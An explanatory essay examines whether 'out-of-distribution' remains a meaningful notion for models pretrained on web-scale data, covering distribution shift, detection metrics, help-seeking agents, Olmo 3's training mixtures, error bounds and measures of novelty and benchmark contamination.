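# Whether "out-of-distribution" stays meaningful for models pretrained on web-scale data

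## What "out-of-distribution" meant for models with small, known training sets

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the model's training data. For a model trained to read handwritten digits, typed letters and television static are OOD. The idea matters because models tend to be reliable on inputs like their training examples and unpredictable on others, often with no outward sign of the difference. Researchers developed it mostly on classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, and on training sets that anyone could download and look through. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 50,000. Language models learn from much of the public web, and it is not obvious that the idea carries over to them.

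### Training distributions and how they shift

To train a classifier that names dog breeds, developers gather photographs, label each with the correct breed, and adjust the model until its answers match the labels. Statistical theory treats the labelled photographs as random draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of picture and label. This distribution is an idealization, because the developers have only the photographs and must assume a process that produced them.

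They usually also assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no draw affects another and every draw comes from the same distribution. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey of the field, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that most models rely on a closed-world assumption, which is that inputs in use are also i.i.d. draws from the training distribution. When that assumption holds, accuracy on photographs held back from training is a fair estimate of accuracy in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe the assumption's failure as a move from a source environment, which supplied the training data, to a target environment, where inputs and correct labels follow a different distribution. The probability of meeting input $x$ with correct label $y$ in training, $p_{\text{train}}(x,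 y)$, then no longer equals the same probability in use, $p_{\text{test}}(x, y)$. In their example, a classifier learns to recognize chairs and bikes in photographs and then has to recognize them in paintings.

If the breed classifier is shown a badly blurred beagle, the right answer is still "beagle", even though such pictures were rare or missing in training. This is called covariate shift. The distribution of inputs changes, so $p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x)$, while the correct answer to each input stays the same, so $p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$. Blur is routinely used to test how models handle this shift. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 75 corruptions, including blur, noise and simulated weather, to test images from the photograph collection ImageNet,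 and asked developers not to train on the corrupted images.

If a dog-breed classifier is shown a cat, no breed on its list is correct. This is semantic shift, the arrival of classes or meanings that were absent from training. Formal definitions differ slightly. The survey by Yang and colleagues defines it as a change in the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$, which also changes the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) let $p(y \mid x)$ change while $p(x)$ stays roughly fixed. The survey's definition fits the cat better, because cats rarely appear in a dataset of dogs, so the inputs change along with the labels.

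Developers can partly correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example according to an estimate of how much more common that input is in use than in training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two weaknesses in this method. The weights have enormous, even infinite, variance unless the two distributions are close together. Worse, without labels from the new environment, nobody can test the assumption that inputs keep the same correct answers, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

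An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a stated body of data, called the reference distribution. When the training set is small, researchers can assemble that data by hand. Anthony and colleagues went through a public collection of skin-lesion images, trained classifiers on 25,266 that showed no ruler, ink or colour chart, and counted 2,358 images with ink marks as OOD. They could do this because they knew what the training data did and did not contain. Even so, they call this boundary operational, arguing that drawing an absolute one in advance would presuppose a perfect detector.

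### Answering anyway, or flagging the input

A good classifier should still label the blurred beagle "beagle", which requires OOD generalization, the ability to answer well on unfamiliar input. It should not name a breed for the cat, which requires OOD detection, the ability to recognize and flag unfamiliar input. *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (Wang and Li, 2024) uses a model trained on seabirds, which should still classify a bird in a forest as a bird but abstain when shown a dog.

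The right response depends partly on what the developers want. Yang and colleagues also define detection as catching inputs to which a model cannot or should not generalize. They give medical imaging as a field where a cautious developer might reject anything that departs from the training data, including blurred images. Detection and generalization can also conflict in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that teaching a classifier to be uncertain on inputs unlike its training data improved detection of most kinds of new class but could significantly hurt accuracy under covariate shift.

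### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector usually computes a novelty score, a number meant to rise as the input becomes less like the reference data. The developer then picks a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it.

Suppose the breed classifier receives five ordinary dog photographs, with novelty scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four cat photographs, with scores of 4, 6, 7 and 9. With the threshold at 5.5, the detector flags three of the four cats, so its recall, the share of OOD inputs that it catches, is 75%. It also flags one of the five dogs, so its false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches every cat but also flags two of the five dogs. Researchers often report the false positive rate at 95% recall. With only four cats, reaching 95% recall means catching all of them, so the false positive rate here is 40%.

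To compare scores without settling on a threshold, they use the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one. In the example there are 20 ways to pair a cat with a dog, and the cat has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (Here the cats are the positive cases. Some papers, Yang and colleagues' survey among them, count the familiar inputs as positive, which leaves the AUROC unchanged so long as the score is reversed as well.)

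The AUROC does not account for how common OOD inputs are. If one photograph in a thousand shows a cat, the detector with its threshold at 5.5 will flag about 200 dogs per thousand photographs for someone to review, and it will still miss the cat a quarter of the time.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested one of the simplest available scores, the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer, and treated a low probability as a sign of novelty. The score was useful for ranking inputs even though its absolute value was a poor guide. A digit classifier shown random noise assigned its top answer an average probability of 91%, but real digits usually received even higher probabilities, so the score separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90.

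### Agents that ask for help

Flagging an unfamiliar input is useful if it leads to a sensible response. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. They wanted a system in a new environment to perform well often and to recognize when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. Handing the decision to a human or a more reliable system is called deference. The case for deference is strongest where mistakes are permanent. Most learning algorithms improve by trial and error, which is unacceptable in a setting like surgery.

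Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent for such settings. It has a set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its surroundings respond to its actions, and it updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. The agent can also defer to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor's policy from its current beliefs and uses them to calculate the value of following the mentor. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses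 the action.

Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also proved that, for any event that has never happened and falls within a chosen class of computational complexity, an agent with $\beta$ close enough to 1 will probably never be the one to cause it. The proof uses a hypothetical world that is identical to the real one until the event occurs, after which reward is zero forever. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds before the event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the hypothetical one under consideration and avoids the event. The true environment must be among the agent's hypotheses, and the calculation is intractable in general. The agent defers after comparing values across hypotheses, without measuring how unusual its input is.

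Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, put familiarity at the centre. At each step $t$ their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who reveals the action that the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ prescribes. The payoff $\mu_t(x, y)$ is the probability that action $y$ on input $x$ avoids catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes payoffs, so it has to reuse what the mentor did on earlier inputs, and this is safe only if knowledge transfers between similar inputs. The assumption, which they call local generalization, is that inputs are points in $\mathbb{R}^n$ and that there is some constant $L > 0$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every step $t$,

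$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The left side is how much the chance of avoiding catastrophe on input $x$ changes if the agent takes the action the mentor would have taken on $x'$. The right side is $L$ times the straight-line distance between the two inputs. If $L$ is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.2 apart, the chance changes by at most 0.02.

In the resulting algorithm, the agent mostly follows a standard learning method. Before acting, it finds the nearest earlier query in which the mentor chose the action it now proposes, and if that query is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor for help. As the run gets longer, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's and its rate of asking goes to zero. The guarantee also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class simple enough to learn when no catastrophe is possible.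 Plaut and colleagues show that without this condition, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost sure to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even though local generalization still holds.

How strong the assumption is depends on what "similar" means. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), which extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn high reward, discusses spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps just above 3 mm, a representation that records size as a single number violates the assumption, and a better one has to place the two spots far apart. The agent need not know that representation or the value of $L$, but it must be able to tell how far the current input is from earlier ones. The 2024 paper suggests that an OOD detector could supply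 this distance. The guarantee then depends on the detector treating inputs as close only when the same action is about equally safe for them.

### From a folder of photographs to the web

Both versions of the asking agent start with no prior knowledge, and their reference data are just the inputs on which they have already asked for help. A modern language model, by contrast, first learns to predict web text in pretraining, its largest training stage (image models of the same generation learn to match pictures with captions). Post-training, which covers later stages such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, then shapes how it behaves. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to each possible next token.

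Those probabilities yield a novelty score for text. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average surprise per token. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, used perplexity to measure how novel a text was. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns the text lower probability; a model that gave each token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. The researchers first trained the language model further on a particular dataset, such as a set of film reviews, and judged novelty against that dataset, so they could still name the reference distribution.

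It is much harder to check whether a feature is absent from the pretraining data as a whole. Anthony and colleagues left CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, and similar models out of their experiments because the pretraining data probably included the study's public test images or pictures much like them. CLIP might already have seen an ink mark that was new to their own classifiers, and they had no way to check.

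A contributor to an online forum on AI safety illustrated the difficulty for text by inventing a "fnurzle", an object that is pink, round, made of glass, noisy, 2.5 inches across, corrugated and sparkly. When asked what would happen if a person standing in a living room let go of one, the language model replied that it would probably shatter, perhaps noisily, and that the pieces might scatter or roll depending on the surface.

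That string of words is almost certainly absent from the training data, but so are most messages longer than a few words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different strings of twenty tokens. If being new were enough to make a string OOD, the label would cover nearly every input and wouldn't help predict failure. The cat example differs because it involved a new class, whereas this model's outputs are tokens from a vocabulary it already has. The blurred beagle is a closer comparison, since it was an odd input with an ordinary answer. But the beagle was odd relative to a known folder of sharp photographs, and nobody can identify such a folder for the fnurzle. Some inputs do seem odd on their own, such as one word repeated 1,700 times and followed by a question mark, and readers of the forum proposed subtler candidates. It is unclear what would make a sensible question in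 ordinary English out-of-distribution.

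## Which distribution a web-scale model was trained on

Anyone who calls the fnurzle question out-of-distribution has to say which reference distribution they mean. A classifier trained on a folder of dog photographs had one obvious reference distribution, but a language model has at least four: the public web, the mixture of documents that developers make from it, the full sequence of training stages, and the distribution over text that the model learns. The same input can be ordinary relative to one of these and very unusual relative to another.

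### From the web to a training mixture

Pike (2024), in *LLMs Aren't Just "Trained On the Internet" Anymore*, argued that the common description of language models as trained on the internet was becoming less true, because laboratories were adding paid human writing, records of how people used their products, and text generated by other models. The web text itself also changes a great deal before training. The research institute Ai2 has documented these changes for its Olmo models, whose training data it publishes.

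In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages without English text, which left about 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies of other pages. Deleting the copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion documents, of which 3.15 billion went into the pretraining mixture, or about one in eighty of the documents crawled. Many of the rest were duplicates.

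French newspaper articles are common on the web but rare in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, because the team tried to filter out pages in French. Someone who took the web as the reference distribution would expect Olmo 3 to handle French much better than its training data warrants.

The developers also changed the proportions of the remaining data. They trained many small models, each on a different blend of sources, and measured how well each one predicted the text of a suite of test tasks. They used the results to estimate how any other blend would perform, then searched for the best one, limiting how often any source could repeat. Test suites that emphasized question answering, mathematics or code led to different blends. Within web text, the developers favoured pages that a quality classifier rated highly. In one example, they dropped the lowest-rated 40% of pages and repeated the top 5%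 seven times.

The table below shows the effect on each kind of text's share of all tokens. The pool is the cleaned data before any reweighting, and mid-training is the stage after pretraining.

| Kind of text | Cleaned pool | Pretraining mixture | Mid-training mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 27.4% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 20.0% |
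| Mathematics | 0.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| Typeset papers and encyclopedias | 0.3% | 0.9% | none |
| Synthetic questions, instructions and reasoning | none | none | 28.3% |

Developers construct a web-scale model's training distribution rather than sample from one that already exists. They choose the mix of data partly to improve the model's results on particular tests. The pool of web data they draw from is not neutral either, because its proportions depend on which pages the crawler reached and which filters had already run.

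### Later training stages

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling whether a given text was in a model's training data, describes mid-training as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture, with updates that shrink as it proceeds. In Olmo 3 this stage covers 100 billion tokens, about 58% of which are synthetic, meaning that a model or another program generated or rewrote the text. For one source, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, then added solutions in Python and in conversational English. Other sources are reasoning traces from other developers' models. Competition problems with solutions talked through step by step are common in this mixture, though unusual on the web.

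Pooling all the stages into a single distribution, weighted by token count, badly understates the influence of mid-training, which would make up less than 2% of the total. In a trial run, the Olmo team trained a model on 5 billion tokens of mostly synthetic mathematics alongside web text, and its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, rose by 38.2 points. Those 5 billion tokens equal less than 0.1% of the pretraining mixture. Ai2 had built the mathematics dataset with GSM8K as its measure of success, so some gain was likely. But a gain that large suggests that how often something occurs in the pooled data is a poor guide to how well the model is prepared for it.

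Post-training is harder still to describe as a distribution. Some of it uses fixed examples, such as good answers to imitate or pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the developers supply prompts and a rule for scoring answers, the model writes the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The text the model learns from therefore changes as the model does. If the model also uses tools, its actions determine what it sees next. A complete list of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model acts and receives a score, would identify the tasks but not what the model saw and did in them.

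The stages also depend on each other. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on generated arithmetic problems. The same arithmetic could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained the models mainly on one setting and varied how often a second appeared, always in its simplest problems. Then they gave every model the same reinforcement learning, with half the problems from each setting. When the second setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, the skills transferred, even to problems with twenty operations.

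Problems in the second setting were in-distribution for all of these models relative to the reinforcement learning data, but some of the models still could not solve them. The 1% threshold comes from tiny models and artificial problems and may well be different for large models. Still, the experiment clearly shows that looking at the last training stage alone is not always enough to judge what is familiar to a model.

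### The distribution the model has learned

The model's own distribution over text can also serve as the reference, as it does for perplexity. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can then judge an input without seeing the training data.

The learned distribution differs from the data, however. Standard language models give every token a nonzero probability, so no string lies strictly outside the distribution, and someone has to choose a threshold below which text counts as out-of-distribution. The model also spreads probability over text that never occurred in training, as it must to generalize. In the prompt that repeats one word 1,700 times, each repetition after the first few dozen is easy to predict, so the text as a whole can have low perplexity even if almost nobody has ever written anything like it. Post-training also raises the probability of answers that people prefer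 or that scoring rules rate highly, whether or not such text is common anywhere.

The appropriate reference distribution depends on the question. The pretraining mixture is a natural choice when asking whether a model can name the tributaries of an obscure river, since most of its factual knowledge comes from there. Its safety training examples matter more to whether it will refuse a dangerous request.

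### What outsiders can inspect

Anyone can look up what a few models were trained on. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage of Olmo 3, along with the larger pools from which they drew it, though the released pretraining mixtures are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, added five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with their training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training). Researchers who want to build their own models can inspect *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text.

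Researchers who have a model's training data can connect its behaviour to particular texts. Ai2 described in September 2026 how the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. A Georgia Tech team looking for the origins of social reasoning found that dialogue-rich writing about relationships between people had an outsized influence, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*.

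The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and its training recipe may differ from the mostly private recipes of the leading commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

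New laws have done little to change this. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publicly document their training data, including its sources, from January 1, 2026, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. The law firm Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted documents in response, but neither named specific datasets. The EU also requires a public summary that follows an official template. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one, though this was before the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

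An outsider who calls a test OOD for one of these companies' models is therefore partly guessing. Even if they wrote the questions last week, they usually can't know whether the developer bought or generated ten thousand similar ones.

### Whether only familiar groups remain

The exact mixture may matter little if it is so broad that nothing important is missing. Zhai (2025) makes this kind of argument in *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on how pretraining works, which divides covariate shift into two cases. In domain generalization, the model may meet inputs that had no chance of appearing in training. In subpopulation shift, only the proportions of possible inputs change, as when a classifier trained mostly on Labradors is used mostly on beagles. Formally, subpopulation shift requires that any set of inputs with probability zero under the training distribution $P$ also has probability zero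 under the new distribution $Q$. For large pretrained models, Zhai argues, "it suffices to study subpopulation shift".

One reason Zhai gives is that the pretraining set is so large that it very probably contains any given test sample. For text, this is false if "sample" means an exact string, as the fnurzle question showed. Zhai's own chapter mentions prompts new to a language model as an example of the problem the chapter addresses.

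The claim is more plausible if $P$ is the idealized distribution behind the data, since any sensible question presumably had some chance of appearing on the web. But then almost any $Q$ qualifies, because the condition excludes only inputs with a probability of exactly zero. Even a question with one chance in $10^{30}$ of appearing meets it. One could also sort inputs into broad groups, such as French prose or algebra problems, and claim that every group occurs somewhere in training. This is plausible for many groups but not very informative, since knowing that a conjecture belongs to the group "mathematics" hardly helps predict whether a model can prove it.

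Zhai's other reason is that developers usually fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) before using it in a new domain. This is truer of a hospital that adapts a model to its own records than of a general assistant, which has to respond to whatever people type. The chapter also considers only covariate shift, so it doesn't cover tasks where familiar inputs have new answers.

Zhai still considers subpopulation shift difficult. The chapter's main conclusion is that generalizing under distribution shift is extremely hard, and it cites a large study in which giving more weight to neglected groups did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. Training minimizes average loss, which barely rises when a model does badly on a rare group.

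### Two error bounds for a rare task

To see how little, suppose that a task with distribution $Q$ makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training mixture and that everything else, with distribution $R$, does not overlap with it:

$$P = \varepsilon Q + (1 - \varepsilon) R$$

A common way to measure how far apart two distributions are is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of examples:

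$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $A$ be the set of the task's possible examples. $Q$ assigns it probability 1 and $P$ assigns it $\varepsilon$, so the difference is $1 - \varepsilon$. No other set gives a larger difference, because $Q(B) - P(B) = (1 - \varepsilon)(Q(B) - R(B))$ for every set $B$, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The distance is therefore $1 - \varepsilon$.

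If the task makes up one millionth of the mixture, the distance is 0.999999, almost the same as if the task were missing. Yet one millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture is about 5.9 million tokens, roughly the length of several dozen novels.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use this distance in a theorem about when step-by-step reasoning works. Let the loss, a penalty for wrong answers, always lie between 0 and $B$, and let risk mean average loss. If $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the model's risk on $n$ training examples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its risk on the test distribution satisfies

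$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, Q) + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The last term accounts for sampling error. The middle term makes the bound uninformative once the distance reaches one half, because that term alone then equals $B$, the largest possible loss. In the example above, the bound is informative only for a task that makes up more than half of the training data. For a one-in-a-million task, the bound is about $2B$.

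The factor of 2 is unnecessary because the loss is never negative, so $B$ times the distance is enough. But the bound then helps only if the training risk and the sampling term add up to less than $\varepsilon B$. If each of the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture counts as one example and $\delta$ is 0.05, the sampling term is about $0.00002B$. For a one-in-a-million task, that is twenty times too large even if the training risk is zero. The proof also assumes that the model was fixed before the sample was drawn. A trained model is fitted to its sample and may have memorized parts of it, so its training risk can be lower than its risk on new examples from the same distribution.

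A more direct bound avoids the distance altogether. The risk on the whole mixture is a weighted average, $R_P = \varepsilon R_Q + (1 - \varepsilon) R_R$, and the second part can't be negative, so

$$R_Q \le \frac{R_P}{\varepsilon}$$

Zhai's discussion of worst-case performance relies on the same kind of condition, that no input is more than a fixed number of times as likely in use as in training. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the model gets 2% of the mixture wrong. Its error rate is then at most 4% on a task that makes up half the mixture, and at most 20% on a task that makes up a tenth. For a task that makes up 1%, the bound is 200%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. For a one-in-a-million task, the bound is informative only if the error rate on the whole mixture is below one in a million.

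All of the model's errors might fall on the rare task, since failing it completely would raise the overall error rate by only a millionth. Better mathematics can't rule this out without some assumption about how the model generalizes from the rest of its training.

An upper bound also cannot show that distance between training and test data causes failure. Zhao and colleagues call their theorem a theoretical foundation for the view that this distance governs how well step-by-step reasoning works. The theorem limits how bad performance can be, and the limit loosens as the distance grows, but actual performance need not get worse. A model that answered every question correctly would satisfy the bound at any distance. The evidence that reasoning fails has to come from their experiments, which use letter-shifting puzzles.

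Total variation also ignores how similar examples are to each other. If every arithmetic question in training ended with a question mark and every test question left it out, the distance would be at its maximum of 1, though few people would expect the model to perform poorly.

A task can therefore occur millions of times in the training data without putting any useful limit on the model's error rate. Even a low loss on the relevant text would not show that the model does the task correctly, because in pretraining the "correct" answer is whatever the author wrote next. Where most pages repeat a misconception, a model that predicts them well will repeat it too.

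## Resemblance to the training data and how much of performance it explains

People who say a web-scale model has "seen everything" usually mean that almost any input resembles something in its training data. Researchers with access to that data can check this directly, but their answers depend heavily on how they measure resemblance.

### Matching word sequences

The strictest method is to search the training data for the exact text. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed the Pile, a public training corpus of 334 billion tokens, so that they could quickly find the longest match for any passage. They counted how many n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens) in Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cut-off date never occur in the Pile.

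Of the two-token runs, 5% were new, compared with 98% of the ten-token runs and, to the nearest percent, 100% of the 100-token runs. The longest run ending at a given position in these documents that also occurs in the Pile averaged under five tokens. The Pile contains many Reddit posts and scientific papers, so this kind of novelty is ordinary in new human writing, and the fnurzle question was new in the same way.

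Long matches are mainly useful for finding copies. Merrill and colleagues sampled documents that the Pile's developers had held back for testing and found that a quarter shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool for Ai2's models, shows which parts of a model's answer occur word for word in its training data.

A prompt can be new as a whole and still consist of very familiar pieces, and short matches also help predict what comes next. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a program that finds the longest passage at the end of the text so far that also appears in a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, and predicts the next token from what followed it there. It is right 47% of the time.

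### The convex hull

Another approach treats inputs as points in space, with one dimension for each pixel, say. A model is then said to interpolate when a new point lies among the training points, and to extrapolate when it lies outside them. The usual boundary is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\text{Hull}(X) = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1 \right\}$$

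In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that nearly all new data of more than about 100 dimensions lies outside the convex hull of the training data. An MNIST digit, with 784 pixels, has 784 dimensions. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in any one direction, and a high-dimensional space has many directions. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N > 2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. The threshold is about 11 trillion examples at 100 dimensions and about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at 200.

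Real images don't fill a ball evenly, so the team tested them too. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the team used more pixels. It also fell exponentially as they used more dimensions of the internal representations of a network trained on ImageNet. With 10 of the 512 dimensions, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull, but with 30 only 1% were.

The hull is therefore a poor test of whether an input is OOD. Nearly all test images drawn from the training distribution fall outside it, even though they are in-distribution by definition and models classify them well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when it is i.i.d. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that whether inputs lie inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will generalize.

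Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that earlier work had looked in the wrong space. A curve may pass through a hundred dimensions, but a single number specifies a point's position along it. A point between two others on the curve can therefore lie outside their convex hull in the larger space.

To find such a simpler description, Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small digit and CIFAR-10 image classifiers to four or eight. The classifiers kept their accuracy, and the vast majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data in the compressed space. Whether these networks interpolate therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

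When each image was represented by 16 numbers, only about half of the test images fell inside the convex hull of the training data, so Bonnasse-Gahot could check whether being inside mattered. Distance to the nearest training example better predicted whether the classifier would be right, and being inside the hull had no reliable effect of its own.

### Similarity of meaning

For web-scale data, researchers usually measure that distance between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or picture, and items with similar content tend to get lists that point in similar directions. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of $x$, the cosine similarity of two items is

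$$s(x, y) = \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \phi(y)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(y) \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers equals 1 when the lists point the same way. An input's resemblance to a training set is its similarity to the nearest item in that set.

This measure can rank inputs that exact matching treats alike. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) used two sets of prompts, generic and specific, none of which occurred word for word in the training data. The specific prompts were closer to the data than the generic ones in all three corpora tested, by 0.02 to 0.04 on average with one embedding model. Sentences from the training corpora were closer still. These differences are small. The comparison also used only 10,000 random documents from each corpus, so a prompt's nearest neighbour in the full corpus may be much closer.

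In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched the complete pretraining data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, to measure how novel the models' writing was. For each text, they retrieved the 100 most similar chunks of the corpus, then compared shorter passages with those chunks using a more precise model. They divided each similarity score by the median score of human writing from outside the corpus. A result of 1 means the text is about as close to the training data as new human writing is, and a higher result means it is closer.

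When SmolLM continued a human-written document, its text scored about 1. Text that the models wrote without context was closer to the corpus. Correct solutions to GSM8K word problems were also relatively close, perhaps because there are few ways to write them. Instruction-tuned models mostly wrote more novel text than their base models. Davydov and colleagues also report that models draw on their training data over much longer passages than exact matching, which misses paraphrases, had suggested.

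The method gives new human writing a score of 1 by construction, so it can't show whether that writing is familiar or novel. The answer depends on how much similarity one requires, and no cosine similarity value is a natural cutoff.

A more novel answer may also be a worse one. The researchers tried to guard against this by keeping only answers marked correct, but one of their examples is doubtful. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, one model replied that it is not harmful and scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned version warned of a blocked digestive system. Its answer counted as far more novel, at 0.51, but the reference answer is that the gum passes through.

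### The same problem in other words

Training text can resemble a test problem without helping a model solve it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates of test problems, meaning training items from which a model could learn all it needs to solve the problem, even if the wording differs. They embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data and all of its post-training data. For each test problem, they retrieved close matches and had a language model judge whether any was a duplicate.

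Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate in the training data, as did 76% of the tested problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Developers' filters mostly look for shared strings, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. For short Python exercises, it is almost literally true that the model has seen everything. One exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written.

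The team then tested how much such duplicates help. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both the rewritten half and the held-out half. When they instead fine-tuned on the non-duplicate training items most similar to the puzzles, accuracy stayed between 65% and 69%.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that topic similarity does not explain the gain. The MuSR comparison is weak evidence for this, because even the most similar items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. MBPP is a better test because its nearest neighbours are much closer. On MBPP, similar items that were not duplicates raised accuracy from 46.4% to 48.8%, which is within the margin of error, while rewritten duplicates raised it to about 54%.

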